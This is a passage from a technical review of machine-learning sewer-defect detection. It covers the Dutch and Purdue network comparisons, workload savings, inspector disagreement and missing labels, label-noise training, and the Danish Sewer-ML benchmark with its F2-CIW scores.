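Meijer and colleagues also trained a copy of the Purdue group's 2018 network on the Dutch images. At 90% recall, the copy had a specificity of 0.375 for fissures, against 0.754 for their own network, and 0.209 for roots, against 0.728. For intruding sealing material, the copy's specificity was only 0.061, below the 0.10 expected from guessing.

The researchers compared the two networks in 144 ways, varying the defect, the measure, the required recall and whether they counted images or pipes. Their own network was significantly better in 81 comparisons and better by a smaller margin in 44. The copy was ahead in the remaining 19, but never significantly. The two networks were much closer when the researchers counted pipes rather than images, with specificities of 0.428 and 0.357 for fissures.

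These results do not show how far the Purdue group's score of close to 90% would have fallen if the group had trained its original system on Dutch images. The researchers copied only the network and not the rest of the Purdue method, such as its way of increasing the number of training images. They also changed the first layer to fit their own images and used one network to detect all twelve defects, whereas the Purdue group trained a separate network for each. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair.

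Haurum and Moeslund (2021), in *Sewer-ML*, later retrained both networks on Danish images, but training failed immediately each time. They suspect the cause was the large number of weights, 269 million in the Purdue design and 135 million in the Dutch one. A comparable small network with nine million weights trained normally. They used the same training settings for every network, so other settings might have worked. This is another reason for caution, because designs this hard to train can give poor results for reasons that have little to do with the images.

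### From scores to workload

Even with a precision of 2%, the detector can save work if a person checks its alarms. The amount saved depends on how much footage the person can skip, which depends mainly on specificity.

Meijer and colleagues compared how many images a person would have to look at to find 90% of the defective ones, with and without the software. Without it, and with defects scattered at random, the person would have to look at 90% of all images, or 1,982,324. With it, the person looks only at the images it flags. At a specificity of 64.9%, it flags 35.1% of the clean images and 90% of the defective ones, about 783,000 in total, which is 60.5% fewer.

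With r for recall, s for specificity and p for prevalence, as before, the calculation comes down to

saving = (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − s)/r)

The researchers repeated it for higher recall and for whole pipes, where the person has to check every pipe that the detector flags.

| Required recall | Specificity, images | Fewer images to review | Specificity, pipes | Fewer pipes to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
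| 90% | 0.649 | 60.5% | 0.372 | 7.6% |
| 95% | 0.452 | 42.0% | 0.284 | 6.2% |
| 99% | 0.180 | 17.0% | 0.113 | 2.6% |

The saving shrinks at higher recall because the last few defects get scores much like those of clean wall. To catch them, the operator has to lower the threshold so far that most clean images also trigger an alarm. Going from 90% to 99% recall finds about 1,590 more defective images but requires a person to review about a million more images, or roughly 650 for each additional defective image found. A utility might accept 90% recall if the missed tenth consists of slight surface wear, but that would be a poor choice if it includes pipes close to collapse. The study does not break the results down by severity.

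Screening whole pipes saves so little mainly because 75% of them have a defect. Even a perfect detector could clear only the remaining 25%, and the formula caps the saving at the same figure, compared with 99.2% for images. The detector is also less specific on pipes, because each pipe is given the highest score among its images, so one false alarm in some 660 images is enough to flag it. Even if specificity had been as high on pipes as on images, the saving at 90% recall would have been only about 15%.

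Precision can make the detector look better than it is when whole pipes are scored. At 90% recall, precision was 71.7% for pipes and 2.1% for images, but flagging every pipe would give a precision of 75%. The AUPR of 0.788 is likewise only a little above the 0.75 expected from guessing. A pipe also counts as correct if the detector misses the real defect but raises a false alarm elsewhere in the same pipe.

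How much reviewing the software saves a utility depends on how its inspectors work. If they can jump from one flagged image to the next, the figure for images is the better estimate. If any alarm means that someone has to review the whole pipe, the figure for pipes applies, and the software barely helps. The saving also varies by defect. At 90% recall, an inspector looking only for intruding connections could skip 90.7% of the images, compared with 27.7% for porous pipe. But inspectors normally look for all defects at once, so these single-defect figures are of limited use in planning.

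### Missing labels and clustered defects

Some of the false alarms are real defects that the inspector did not record. Meijer and colleagues cite an estimate that inspectors miss about 25% of defects, which would mean that about 480 images of fissures have no fissure label. They conclude that the network's true precision and specificity are probably higher than reported.

Adding the missing labels would probably improve the network's precision only slightly. If the 17,663 labelled images are 75% of the real total, about 5,900 defective images have no label. Even if the network flagged all of them, its precision at 90% recall would rise only from about 2% to 2.8%.

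Missing labels on defects that extend along a pipe may matter more, because an inspector may record such a defect at only a few points. The set has 219 images labelled with settled deposits, from 164 pipes, or about 1.3 images per pipe. The images are 5 cm apart, so a deposit one metre long would span about twenty of them. If only one or two carry the label, the network's correct detections in the rest count as false alarms.

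The researchers suspect something like this, because the defects with the worst results on single images held up comparatively well on whole pipes. The AUROC for attached deposits went from 0.726 on images to 0.711 on pipes, while for defective connections, which are confined to one spot, it dropped from 0.961 to 0.577. Missing labels along the pipe would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not have an inspector recheck any of the false alarms.

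The researchers' workload estimate probably overstates the time saved, because it is based on the number of images removed, and inspectors view images as a sequence, each 5 cm from the last. Defects are not scattered at random, so inspectors can already pass quickly over long clean stretches, which are also what the software is best at removing. For fissures, the calculation gives a reduction of 72.6%, a factor of almost four, which the researchers call "almost certainly an overestimation".

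They concluded that the network was not good enough to work without a person, but could reduce the number of images a person has to review. In the thesis, Meijer expects the 60.5% to mean a sizeable reduction in workload. However, that figure was calculated from image counts, and the study did not time inspectors using the software.

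## How often trained inspectors disagree

The estimate that inspectors miss about a quarter of all defects comes from *The consistency of visual sewer inspection data* by Dirksen, Clemens and colleagues (2011), which other papers usually date to 2013, when it appeared in print. Dirksen's team examined whether different people produce the same record of the same sewer, using examination answers from courses for sewer inspectors, records from day-to-day work, and repeated interpretations of the same inspection results. The results were hard to reproduce in all three. Nearly every published detector score depends on records like these.

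### Noticing, describing and grading

Inspectors missed about 25% of the defects but reported one that wasn't there in only a few percent of cases. Stanić told students that the difference arises because people cannot process everything they see. An inspector who concentrates on one defect can also overlook the next. Experienced and inexperienced inspectors did equally well in the examination results.

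The inspector then has to describe the defect in the standard codes. According to Stanić, a wrong description was more likely than a right one. Caradot, Rouault and colleagues (*Evaluation of uncertainties in sewer condition assessment*, 2017) put the chance of an incorrect observation under EN 13508-2 at over 50%, counting recognition and description together. In the final step, judging how serious the findings are, the experts differed systematically, which suggests that some were regularly stricter than others.

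Describing a defect is therefore the least reliable step, but many of the errors are harmless, since few repair decisions depend on whether a deposit is fine or coarse. Confusing a crack with a break is more serious because, in the grading method that Caradot and colleagues used, a break with visibly displaced pieces puts the whole pipe in the second-worst class, and a complete collapse puts it in the worst.

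Inspectors could all agree and still be wrong. Stanić reported no obvious correlation between visual inspections and tests on cores drilled from sewer walls, though the core tests had their own problems, such as damage from drilling.

### Long lists of codes

Some of the disagreement comes from the coding systems. Van der Steen, Dirksen and Clemens (2014) found that more detailed systems made inspectors worse at recognising defects, according to *On the influence of input data uncertainty on sewer deterioration models* (2021), a study from Trondheim, Norway. People can handle only a limited amount of information, and each additional way to describe a defect gives them another chance to make a mistake.

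*Quality of visual sewer inspection data*, a 2013 poster by Dirksen, Van der Steen and colleagues, uses the examination answers of Dutch inspectors who had completed their training to show which defects inspectors confuse. One photograph showed a crack along the top and bottom of a pipe. 36% of the candidates called it a fissure, 26% a collapse and 18% both. The poster reports that two thirds recognised the crack, although these figures add up to 80%. For another photograph, the candidates disagreed over whether it showed a fissure, a defective connection, a displaced joint or infiltration.

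The candidates also mixed up attached deposits, settled deposits and soil that had entered the pipe, and they often overlooked intruding sealing material and mechanical damage. The examination used only ten photographs, so Dirksen and colleagues suspected there were many more ambiguities. They called for a far simpler European system.

Denmark and Norway already group cracks, breaks and collapses under one heading, and Norway's 2018 guideline adds photographs of the defects. The shared heading also removes one source of inconsistency in a detector's training labels, because nearly identical pictures are no longer labelled "fissure" in one case and "break" in another, but it doesn't add cracks that the inspector failed to log.

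### Two inspections of the same pipe

Caradot and colleagues measured errors in the final grade, using pipes that the German city of Braunschweig had inspected twice. A formula turned the inspectors' codes into a grade from 1 (good) to 4 (in urgent need of rehabilitation). The researchers left out renovated pipes and kept only pairs of inspections no more than three years apart, assuming that a sewer hardly deteriorates in that time.

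Of the remaining 891 pipes, 559 (63%) received the same grade in both inspections. Two inspectors who assigned the same mix of grades at random would have agreed on about 34%. Thirty-one pipes received the best grade in one inspection and the worst in the other.

Disagreement alone does not reveal which inspection was wrong. The researchers therefore assumed that each pipe has a real condition k, and that an inspection gives it grade i with a fixed probability P(i|k). If the two inspections err independently, the number of pipes graded first i and then j should be about

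N(i, j) = Σ R(k) · P(i|k) · P(j|k)

summed over the four conditions, where R(k) is the number of pipes really in condition k. A computer searched for values of R and P that reproduced the observed counts, with these results:

| Real condition | Graded correctly | Graded too favourably | Graded too harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 84.5% | – | 15.5% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 19.4% | 10.5% |
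| 4 (poor) | 79.1% | 20.9% | – |

The inspections identified 79% of the pipes in the worst condition (recall). Only 68% of the pipes they graded as worst were in that condition (precision), because most pipes are in better condition. About 7% of the pipes graded 4 were actually in condition 1. Grades of 1 were more reliable, with 90.5% correct.

These figures are less certain than the decimal places make them look. The counts give ten equations for fifteen unknowns, so different sets of probabilities can fit them equally well. The published values are averages over 50 searches from different starting points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points for the 79.1% figure and 8.7 points for the 58.8% figure.

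The assumption that inspectors make errors independently is a bigger concern. If both inspectors miss the same crack because it is under water, the method counts their agreement as evidence that the grade is right. Caradot and colleagues acknowledge that matching grades can be "consistently wrong". The true share of poor pipes graded too favourably is therefore probably higher than 21%.

For the city as a whole, the errors largely cancelled out. Inspections put 14.1% of the pipes in the worst class, while an estimated 12.2% were actually in that condition. A utility can use such grades to estimate how much of its network is in poor condition, but they are less reliable for deciding which pipes to dig up.

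Agreement rates differed in other cities. Sousa and colleagues (2014) found that inspectors gave the same grade to 75% of the pipes in 25 km of Portuguese trunk sewer, with good agreement on the most severe defects. Hüben (2002) found matching grades for less than 50% of pipes in a German city. Müller (2005) found matching grades for 45% of 307 pipes, but only 65% of those had the same defects in both reports, so both the grade and the defects matched for about three pipes in ten.

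In these studies a crew usually filmed the pipe again, so the cleaning, the lighting or the camera may have changed. The Trondheim researchers avoided this problem by regrading the original videos of 40 concrete pipes. The second reader, who did not see the original grades, was untrained, but an expert checked the work. The new grade was the same as the original for 21 pipes, worse for 15 and better for four.

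*On the influence of input data uncertainty on sewer deterioration models* treats the second reader's worse grades as false positives and concludes that the result conflicts with Braunschweig, where overly favourable grades were the more common error. But nobody examined the pipes to check which grades were right. If the second reader's were right, the original inspectors had been too lenient, which would agree with Braunschweig.

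The Trondheim errors did not cancel out, either. In a forecast based on the original grades, half the pipes stayed in the best class for 35 to 40 years. When the researchers allowed for the differences they had found, that period fell to 10 to 15 years.

### What missing labels do to a test

Suppose some footage contains 100 real defects, and inspectors labelled 75 of them and added no false labels. A perfect detector would raise 100 alarms, while one that had learned to copy the inspectors exactly would raise 75.

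| | Perfect detector | Copy of the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 100 | 75 |
| Alarms that match a label | 75 | 75 |
| Precision against the labels | 75% | 100% |
| Recall against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| F1 against the labels | 86% | 100% |
| Real defects missed | 0 | 25 |

The copy scores higher on the test than the perfect detector. The 25 defects the copy missed do not lower its score, because an image counts as a correct pass when neither the inspector nor the detector reported anything. The tester needs information from someone who can spot defects that both missed, which more footage with the same kind of labels would not provide.

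Measured recall can still be accurate when inspectors miss defects, if the detector is as likely to find the defects they missed as the ones they labelled. Suppose there are 100 defects and inspectors label 75 of them. A detector that finds 80% of each group will find 60 of the labelled defects, so its measured recall will correctly be 80%. If it instead finds 70 of the labelled defects and only five of the other 25, its measured recall will be 93%, although it has found only 75% of all the defects.

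The second case is more realistic because a faint crack in poor light is hard for both people and software, and the software learned from what people had recorded.

### Whether a model can be better than its labels

Meijer argues that one can hardly expect a model to outperform its training data, and that a network trained on inspectors' labels can at best reach human parity. As a general rule, this is too strong. Imagine 1,000 nearly identical pictures of a crack, of which inspectors labelled 750 and overlooked the rest at random. A network that cannot tell the labelled pictures from the others gives them all about the same score, ŷ. Without extra weight on missed defects, its average training error for the group is

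error = −[0.75 · log ŷ + 0.25 · log(1 − ŷ)]

which is smallest when ŷ is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the network flags all 1,000 pictures, including the 250 that the inspectors missed. It has learned from labels with 75% recall and reached 100%.

This fails when inspectors tend to overlook the same kind of defect. If they label only one in ten pictures of intruding sealing material, the score that best fits the labels is 0.1 for each of those pictures, and the network marks them all as free of defects, which is worse than the labels it was trained on. A lower threshold might catch these defects but would also raise more false alarms. If inspectors never label a certain kind of defect, the labels don't train the network to score it differently from clean wall.

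Random errors can do lasting damage too, because a large network can memorise wrong labels. It usually learns the common patterns first, so some training methods discard labels that the network fits poorly early on. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues, 2024) tested one of these methods, co-teaching, in which two networks select training labels for each other. The researchers, from the water company Veolia, started with 2,100 aerial photographs and falsified 20% of the training labels in two ways. The table gives mean average precision, which here is averaged over label classes and doesn't involve bounding boxes.

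| Training labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80.9% | 79.9% | – |
| 20% reversed at random | 49.0% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
| Half the true labels deleted, as many false ones added | 40.1% | 41.9% | 78.5% |

Both kinds of label error were random, but co-teaching could correct only the first, random reversal. Under random reversal, 80% of the objects that were present kept their label, and 20% of the absent ones gained a false one. In the second version, 50% of present objects kept their label and 12.5% of absent ones gained a false one, so a present object was as likely to be unlabeled as labeled. Chelouche and colleagues' method raised the score on the second version to 50.0%, still far below the 78.5% possible with the wrong labels removed. Errors average out only if enough of the labels are right and there are enough similar images.

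The researchers then trained the network on 70% of 249,093 sewer images from 175,011 inspection reports. Experts relabelled 6,131 of the images set aside for testing. On this test, ordinary training scored 56.0%, co-teaching 55.7% and the researchers' own method 56.6%. They took this to mean that real sewer labels contain errors of the harder, mixed kind. The small gain could also be due to blind spots that inspectors share or limits in the network unrelated to labels.

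These scores compare training methods with one another, so they do not show whether a network can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. To test this, someone would have to score both the network's output and the inspectors' original labels against the experts' labels.

A network has the advantage over inspectors of giving the same answer every time it is given the same image. Boogaard, Cherqui and colleagues (2024), in a handbook chapter on sewer inspection, write that computer vision could outperform people in consistency. That would make inspections easier to compare from year to year, but a consistent detector also repeats the same mistake in every pipe.

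### Labels in two studies from 2026

*A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (Le, Ma and Straccia, July 2026) presents a system that predicts defect codes from an image and applies 19 rules to turn them into a severity from 1 to 5. Its accuracy was 17.9% higher than that of a network that predicts severity directly. The severities used to test it came from five large language models rather than from engineers grading the images. Each model read the inspectors' written notes and gave a severity, and the researchers rounded the average. For example, a note that recorded a partial collapse and small roots led to a severity of 4.

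The score therefore measures agreement with severity labels that five language models generated from an inspector's notes. If the inspector overlooked a crack, the note omits it, and all five models receive the same incomplete description. Using five models can reduce their random errors but not the inspector's. Images with the same note also received the same severity label, however different they looked. Only four of the 326 test images were in the worst class, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points of that class's recall.

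Yildizli, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised learning for multi-label sewer defect classification*, looked for label errors in Sewer-ML, the public Danish image set. They took 4,202 images, chosen to avoid obvious errors, and used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each into a list of numbers. They plotted these so that similar images lay close together, then inspected images that were far from others with the same label. They report errors even in the labels that serve as the correct answers. An unusual but correctly labelled image can also lie far from the others, so distance alone does not prove an error.

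They also report that training first on unlabelled images reduces the harm from wrong labels. With 35,360 labelled images, this raised F1 from 68.58% to 69.55%. But they scored both networks against Sewer-ML's own labels, so the improvement does not show how either would do against corrected labels.

### Better labels for training and testing

One remedy is to have several people read each image independently. Suppose three readers each find 75% of the defects and wrongly flag 5% of the clean images, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote would find only 84% of the defects. Accepting anything that at least one reader reports would find 98%, but would also wrongly flag about 14% of the clean images. Because inspectors miss defects far more often than they report false ones, a good compromise is to have an expert check anything that only one reader reported.

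Chelouche and colleagues used a more refined form of voting for their test images. Three of eight experts assessed each image, and a statistical method estimated how often each expert erred and gave more weight to the reliable ones. Like the Braunschweig calculation, such methods usually assume that the experts' errors are independent, so they cannot correct a mistake that all three make.

*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which introduces a set of images of damaged infrastructure, reports that independent reading did not work. The annotators disagreed too often about whether there was a defect at all, and a majority vote could not replace expertise. Instead, an outside company labelled the images in batches. Experts reviewed each batch, sent it back if more than 10% of the labels were false or missed, and otherwise corrected the errors they found. This is cheaper than having several experts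 read every image, but an expert who sees a finished label may be inclined to accept it.

Another option is to reread only the alarms that have no matching label. In the example with 100 defects, this would raise the perfect detector's precision from 75% to 100%, because all 25 unmatched alarms are real. It would not change the copy's precision, because the copy has no unmatched alarms.

To find defects that both the inspectors and the detector missed, someone also has to re-examine a random sample of the images that neither marked as defective. This takes a lot of work when defects are rare. In the Dutch image set, if inspectors missed a quarter of the defective images, about 0.27% of the images without a defect label would show a defect. A reader would have to check about 11,000 of these images to find 30 with defects, and more if the detector had already flagged some of the defective ones.

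Training on unlabelled images first could make careful labelling more affordable. Yildizli and colleagues' network had a higher F1 but lower recall than networks trained on all 1.04 million labelled Sewer-ML images. They use a labelling rate of one minute per image, taken from ordinary photographs. At that rate, labelling 35,360 images three times would take about 1,770 hours, while labelling 1.04 million once would take more than 17,000. Sewer images probably take longer, and trained inspectors cost more than ordinary annotators.

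Better labels also matter when a utility compares a detector with its inspectors. According to UNITRACC's *Toronto Assesses Its Assets*, NASSCO, the American association behind PACP, requires human operators to code with at least 85% accuracy. Engineers in Toronto set the same minimum for software and also required it to find every severe defect. Neither requirement is easy to check against a single inspector's report, because a severe defect missing from the report would also be missing from the test.

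## Sewer-ML, the large public benchmark

The public image set Sewer-ML also takes its labels from ordinary inspection reports. Haurum and Moeslund released it in 2021, a year after they published a survey attributing the field's slow progress partly to a lack of shared data. It contains 1,300,201 images from 75,618 videos, which three Danish water utilities collected between 2011 and 2019. Licensed inspectors coded every video under the Danish standard. The set includes concrete and clay pipes, as well as plastic and relined pipes, which few earlier studies covered.

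### From inspection videos to labelled images

For every code in a report, Haurum and Moeslund took one frame from the matching moment in the video. Several things can be in view at once, so they also gave the frame any other code logged up to 0.3 metres behind that point or 1 metre ahead of it. For example, if an inspector logged roots at 20.0 metres and a crack at 20.8, the frame for the roots has both labels. But if the inspector had turned the camera to the wall to show the roots, the crack may be out of view, and a network that correctly reports no crack loses points. Haurum and Moeslund chose the two distances by looking at examples and acknowledge that the method is noisy.

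The Danish standard has 18 categories. One is the water level, and a network has to recognise the other 17. Of these 17, eleven cover damage, deposits and other faults, and six cover places where another pipe joins the sewer. An image counts as "defective" if it has any of the 17 labels, even if it shows only a sound branch pipe.

The "normal" images come from stretches without codes, at one frame per metre. Each is at least a metre from the nearest code, with no long defect running through the stretch, and was taken while the vehicle moved forward at an average of no more than 0.25 metres per second. These rules exclude many doubtful images, but probably also some of the blurred and awkward ones that occur in daily use. They may also let a network separate many normal images from the rest by camera angle alone.

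The inspection software had printed text on the videos, sometimes including the defect codes. To stop networks from using this text, the researchers trained another network to find it and then blurred it. The text detector's average precision was 98.9% on 2,305 frames, and the researchers concluded that leakage was not a problem. However, the blurred patches are still in the pictures, and in principle a network could learn that a patch where codes normally appear means the inspector had logged something.

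Haurum and Moeslund split the dataset by video, with about 80% of the labels for training and the rest shared equally between validation and testing. The test set has 130,026 images from 7,570 videos. No video appears in more than one part, which prevents the leakage that splitting the images at random would cause. The test labels are secret, so researchers upload their predictions to a website for scoring, which makes it much harder to tune a network to the test images. But Haurum and Moeslund assigned the videos at random, so the test covers new inspections by the same three utilities, not a new city.

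### The share of normal images

Normal images make up 53% of Sewer-ML, compared with 99.2% of the Dutch set that Meijer and colleagues used. On the project page, Haurum and Moeslund call Sewer-ML representative of the "real life distribution of classes". This is fair for the relative frequency of the classes, which they did not balance, but not for the share of normal images, which depends on how many frames they took from uneventful stretches of pipe.

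The difference greatly affects precision. The best algorithm in the 2021 comparison correctly passed 90.0% of the normal test images, and its published scores imply that it flagged 91.0% of the others, so about 89% of its alarms on the test set were correct. With the same recall and specificity at the Dutch prevalence of 0.8%, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. Ordinary Danish footage would contain somewhat more frames to flag, since the 17 classes include undamaged connections, but most frames would still be normal.

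### How F2-CIW works

The main score on Sewer-ML is F2-CIW, where CIW stands for class-importance weight. Its calculation starts with an F2 score for each class, 5PR / (4P + R), where P is the class's precision and R is its recall.

The next step is to weight the classes by cost. The Danish standard gives each class points for its economic consequences, and the researchers divided these by the highest value. Cracks, breaks and collapses therefore have a weight of 1, and settled deposits have 0.0811. The final score is the weighted average

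F2-CIW = Σ (CIW · F2) / Σ CIW

summed over the 17 classes. The number of images in a class does not affect its weight.

In a hypothetical test with two classes, stains appear in 10,000 images and have a weight of 0.1, while breaks appear in 100 images and have a weight of 0.9. The table compares a first model with two attempts to improve it.

| | Stains: precision, recall | Stains: F2 | Breaks: precision, recall | Breaks: F2 | F2-CIW |
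|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60%, 60% | 60% | 20%, 40% | 33% | 36% |
| Better on stains | 90%, 90% | 90% | 20%, 40% | 33% | 39% |
| Better on breaks | 60%, 60% | 60% | 50%, 80% | 71% | 70% |

The second model finds 3,000 more stains than the first and scores three points higher. Its recall over both classes combined is 90%, up from 60%, which would look like a great improvement if the score pooled all the images. The third model finds only 40 more breaks, with fewer false alarms, and scores 34 points higher.

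F2-CIW leaves out normal images because they have no cost weight. Researchers report a separate F1 for them, called F1-Normal, which is low for a network that flags a defect in every image. F2 alone can be high for such a network. One that Haurum and Moeslund tested reported a displaced joint in every test image and still had an F2 of 65.5% for that class, because 27.5% of the images contain one. If only 1% did, its F2 would be 4.8%.

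The weights also don't account for severity. A fine crack and a collapsed pipe belong to the same class, so missing either one lowers the score equally.

### The first comparison

Haurum and Moeslund trained twelve algorithms on the set, six from sewer research and six from general image classification. Three failed to train, including the networks of Kumar and Meijer, and the others often performed poorly. Myrans and colleagues' method had been over 80% accurate at separating defective from normal images in its own set of 1,000 images. On Sewer-ML, it scored 27.5% on F1-Normal and 4.1% on F2-CIW. The comparison is not entirely fair to the method, because Haurum and Moeslund had to work out some of the settings themselves.

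TResNet-L, a general-purpose convolutional network, was the best single network for identifying classes, with an F2-CIW of 54.75%. A much smaller network by Xie and colleagues was better at recognising normal pipe, with an F1-Normal of 90.62% against TResNet-L's 79.88%. The researchers combined the two, using Xie's network to detect whether an image shows any class and then TResNet-L to identify the classes. This combination scored an F2-CIW of 55.11% and an F1-Normal of 90.94%, and became the benchmark for later work.

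The table gives its results on the hidden test set, with the costliest classes first.

| Class (Danish code) | Weight | Test images | Recall | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks, breaks and collapses (RB) | 1.00 | 5,501 | 84.0% | 14.8% | 43.4% |
| Lateral reinstatement cuts (OS) | 0.90 | 530 | 65.5% | 13.4% | 36.8% |
| Displaced joint (FS) | 0.64 | 35,781 | 91.5% | 71.9% | 86.8% |
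| Surface damage (OB) | 0.55 | 23,264 | 91.5% | 62.7% | 83.8% |
| Connection with construction changes (OK) | 0.44 | 19,420 | 88.8% | 65.0% | 82.7% |
| Chiselled connection (PH) | 0.42 | 2,962 | 88.8% | 30.2% | 64.0% |
| Drilled connection (PB) | 0.42 | 833 | 71.1% | 20.3% | 47.4% |
| Connection with transition profile (OP) | 0.38 | 533 | 83.9% | 34.8% | 65.4% |
| Roots (RO) | 0.36 | 2,684 | 84.7% | 10.4% | 35.0% |
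| Infiltration (IN) | 0.31 | 3,235 | 85.2% | 21.4% | 53.4% |
| Production error (PF) | 0.29 | 1,949 | 78.5% | 23.0% | 52.9% |
| Obstacle (FO) | 0.25 | 649 | 77.8% | 2.7% | 11.9% |
| Attached deposits (BE) | 0.23 | 8,720 | 82.0% | 30.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruding sealing material (IS) | 0.18 | 924 | 76.5% | 6.7% | 24.7% |
| Deformation (DE) | 0.16 | 2,307 | 65.2% | 15.5% | 39.7% |
| Branch pipe (GR) | 0.09 | 6,726 | 81.7% | 37.4% | 66.1% |
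| Settled deposits (AF) | 0.08 | 9,182 | 82.4% | 28.1% | 59.5% |

RB and OS are the two costliest classes, with 28% of the total weight between them, and both are among the worst recognised. OS refers to the openings that crews cut in a new pipe lining to reconnect the side pipes it has covered. If the benchmark had scored 80% on both classes and the same on everything else, its F2-CIW would have been 66.4%.

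The benchmark finds five in six of the RB images, but about six in seven of its RB alarms are false. Haurum and Moeslund attribute the low score to the variety within the class and to the resemblance between cracks and fine roots. The false alarms come partly from the training method too. The researchers made missed classes count for more the rarer they were, about 22 times as much as a false alarm for RB and 224 times for OS. If an image has a chance q of showing a class and a miss has weight w, the score that minimises the training error is

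ŷ = w·q / (w·q + 1 − q)

With these weights, ŷ passes the 0.5 threshold when q exceeds the class's share of the training images. For OS, q only has to exceed 0.44%.

Putting Xie's network in front of TResNet-L barely changes the F2 score for OS, from 36.7% to 36.8%, but it greatly changes the errors. TResNet-L alone found 477 of the 530 OS images (90.0%). The combination finds only 347, because Xie's network passes many of the others as normal. F2 stays almost the same because the combination also raises about 1,650 fewer false OS alarms. A utility that wants to find these openings might well prefer TResNet-L alone, even though the combination has the higher overall score.

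### Scores up to late 2026

Later teams went well beyond 55%. Two of the new designs, CT-GAT and MSHViT, came from the Aalborg group and its partners in Barcelona. *Multi-Task Classification of Sewer Pipe Defects and Properties* (Haurum, Madadi and colleagues, 2021) describes CT-GAT, a single network trained to recognise defects and pipe properties together and to use what it learned about which ones tend to coincide. *Multi-scale hybrid vision transformer and Sinkhorn tokenizer for sewer defect classification* (Haurum, Madadi and colleagues, 2022) describes MSHViT, which adds a small transformer to a convolutional network so that it can relate distant parts of the picture. For example, a displaced joint in one corner makes roots in another more likely.

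Newaz, Abdeldguerfi and colleagues (2023) extended MSHViT in *Dual-Stream Attention Transformers for Sewer Defect Classification* by training it on the movement between video frames as well as on the images. The highest score comes from MA-Q2L, a transformer-based network by Zuo, Sheng and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-label Sewer Pipe Defect Recognition with Mask Attention Feature Enhancement*. That paper also lists a result by Hu and colleagues (2023) that is available only for the validation set. The most recent scores, from September 2026, are in *Vision Transformer-Based Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Multi-Label Sewer Defect Classification* by Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026).

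| Model | F2-CIW, validation set | F2-CIW, hidden test set | F1-Normal, hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, Haurum and Moeslund (2021) | 55.4% | 55.1% | 90.9% |
| CT-GAT, Haurum and colleagues (2021) | 61.7% | 60.6% | 91.6% |
| MSHViT, Haurum and colleagues (2022) | 61.7% | 60.1% | 92.1% |
| Hu and colleagues (2023) | 63.4% | not reported | not reported |
| DS-MSHViT, Newaz and colleagues (2023) | 63.2% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
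| MA-Q2L, Zuo and colleagues (2024) | 73.2% | 72.0% | 92.1% |
| Large transformer, Fang and colleagues (2026) | 67.1% | 65.7% | 92.7% |
| Mid-sized transformer, Fang and colleagues (2026) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 88.2% |
| Small convolutional network, Fang and colleagues (2026) | 66.0% | 65.7% | 89.5% |

The validation and test scores differ by less than two points in every row that has both. Developers who chose their settings on the validation set therefore gained little unfair advantage.

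Fang and colleagues report that their large transformer ranks first on the public leaderboard, 7.6 points ahead of the next entry. They compare it with a "previous best published result" of 54.24%, but CT-GAT, MSHViT, DS-MSHViT and MA-Q2L had all scored higher than that on the hidden test set. MA-Q2L scored more than six points higher than the large transformer, so the leaderboard is evidently incomplete. Researchers have also had trouble using the test. Newaz and colleagues could not give test scores for some of their models because the competition had ended. A forum user, cczzyy (2024), could not upload results after the organisers moved the server (*Issue with Submitting Test Set Predictions Due to Server Migration*).

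The 2026 scores are also a poor guide to what the newest networks could do, because Fang's transformers build on a design from 2021 and the small network on one from 2019. The small network is a twentieth the size of the large transformer and scores about the same on F2-CIW, but it is worse at recognising normal pipe.

Some of the progress since 2021 came from better training rather than new sewer-specific designs. Haurum and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with different class weights and reached 57.5% on the hidden test set, against 53.2% for the larger ResNet-101 in the first comparison. MA-Q2L builds on a general-purpose classifier that already scored 71.3% on the validation set, and the sewer-specific changes added 1.9 points. Image size mattered more. In a trial on a sixteenth of the images, Zuo and colleagues raised F2-CIW from 63.3% to 67.0% by doubling the width and height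 from 224 to 448 pixels. Larger images should help with cracks, which can be less than a pixel wide at the smaller size.

### Whether the costly classes improved

Models have clearly become better at recognizing cracks, breaks and collapses (RB), at least on the validation set. Newaz and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points over MSHViT for RB. Zuo's team doubled the training penalty for errors on four weak classes, including RB and OS, and reports an average gain of over 20 points over MSHViT for RB and intruding sealing material.

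There is less evidence for OS. Haurum's CT-GAT recognised OS openings better than the same network did without links between classes. Zuo's team still treats OS as a bottleneck and found that its model could mistake the unlit far end of a pipe for an OS opening.

The overall scores suggest that RB and OS, taken together, have improved. If both had stayed at their 2021 benchmark scores, MA-Q2L would have needed a weighted average of 84.5% on the other 15 classes to reach its test score. Those classes averaged 61.0% in the benchmark, and some, such as obstacles, scored far lower. It is therefore unlikely that only those 15 classes improved, but the calculation cannot separate RB from OS. Fang and colleagues give no scores by class for their 2026 models, so it is unknown whether those models do better on either class.

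### What the benchmark improved and what it left open

Sewer-ML fixed many of the problems described in Haurum and Moeslund's survey. Researchers can train on more than a million images, run published code and compare their networks on the same test. The cost weights also make it harder for a network to score well by detecting displaced joints while missing breaks. Sewer-ML is a far better test for choosing between two classifiers than the small private image sets of earlier studies.

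Sewer-ML is less useful for predicting how much work a detector would save a utility. The selection rules left out some ordinary footage, such as clean stretches where the crew drove too fast. From the stretches that qualified, the researchers kept only one frame per metre, which is one frame in a hundred at 0.25 metres per second and 25 frames a second. The resulting images are nearly balanced between normal and "defective", whereas most ordinary footage shows no defect.

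The labels also follow Danish practice, which puts cracks, breaks and collapses under a single heading. A network trained on them cannot supply the separate codes that Dutch inspectors use for fissures and collapses. The score does not cover severity, clock position or distance along the pipe, all of which an inspection report needs.

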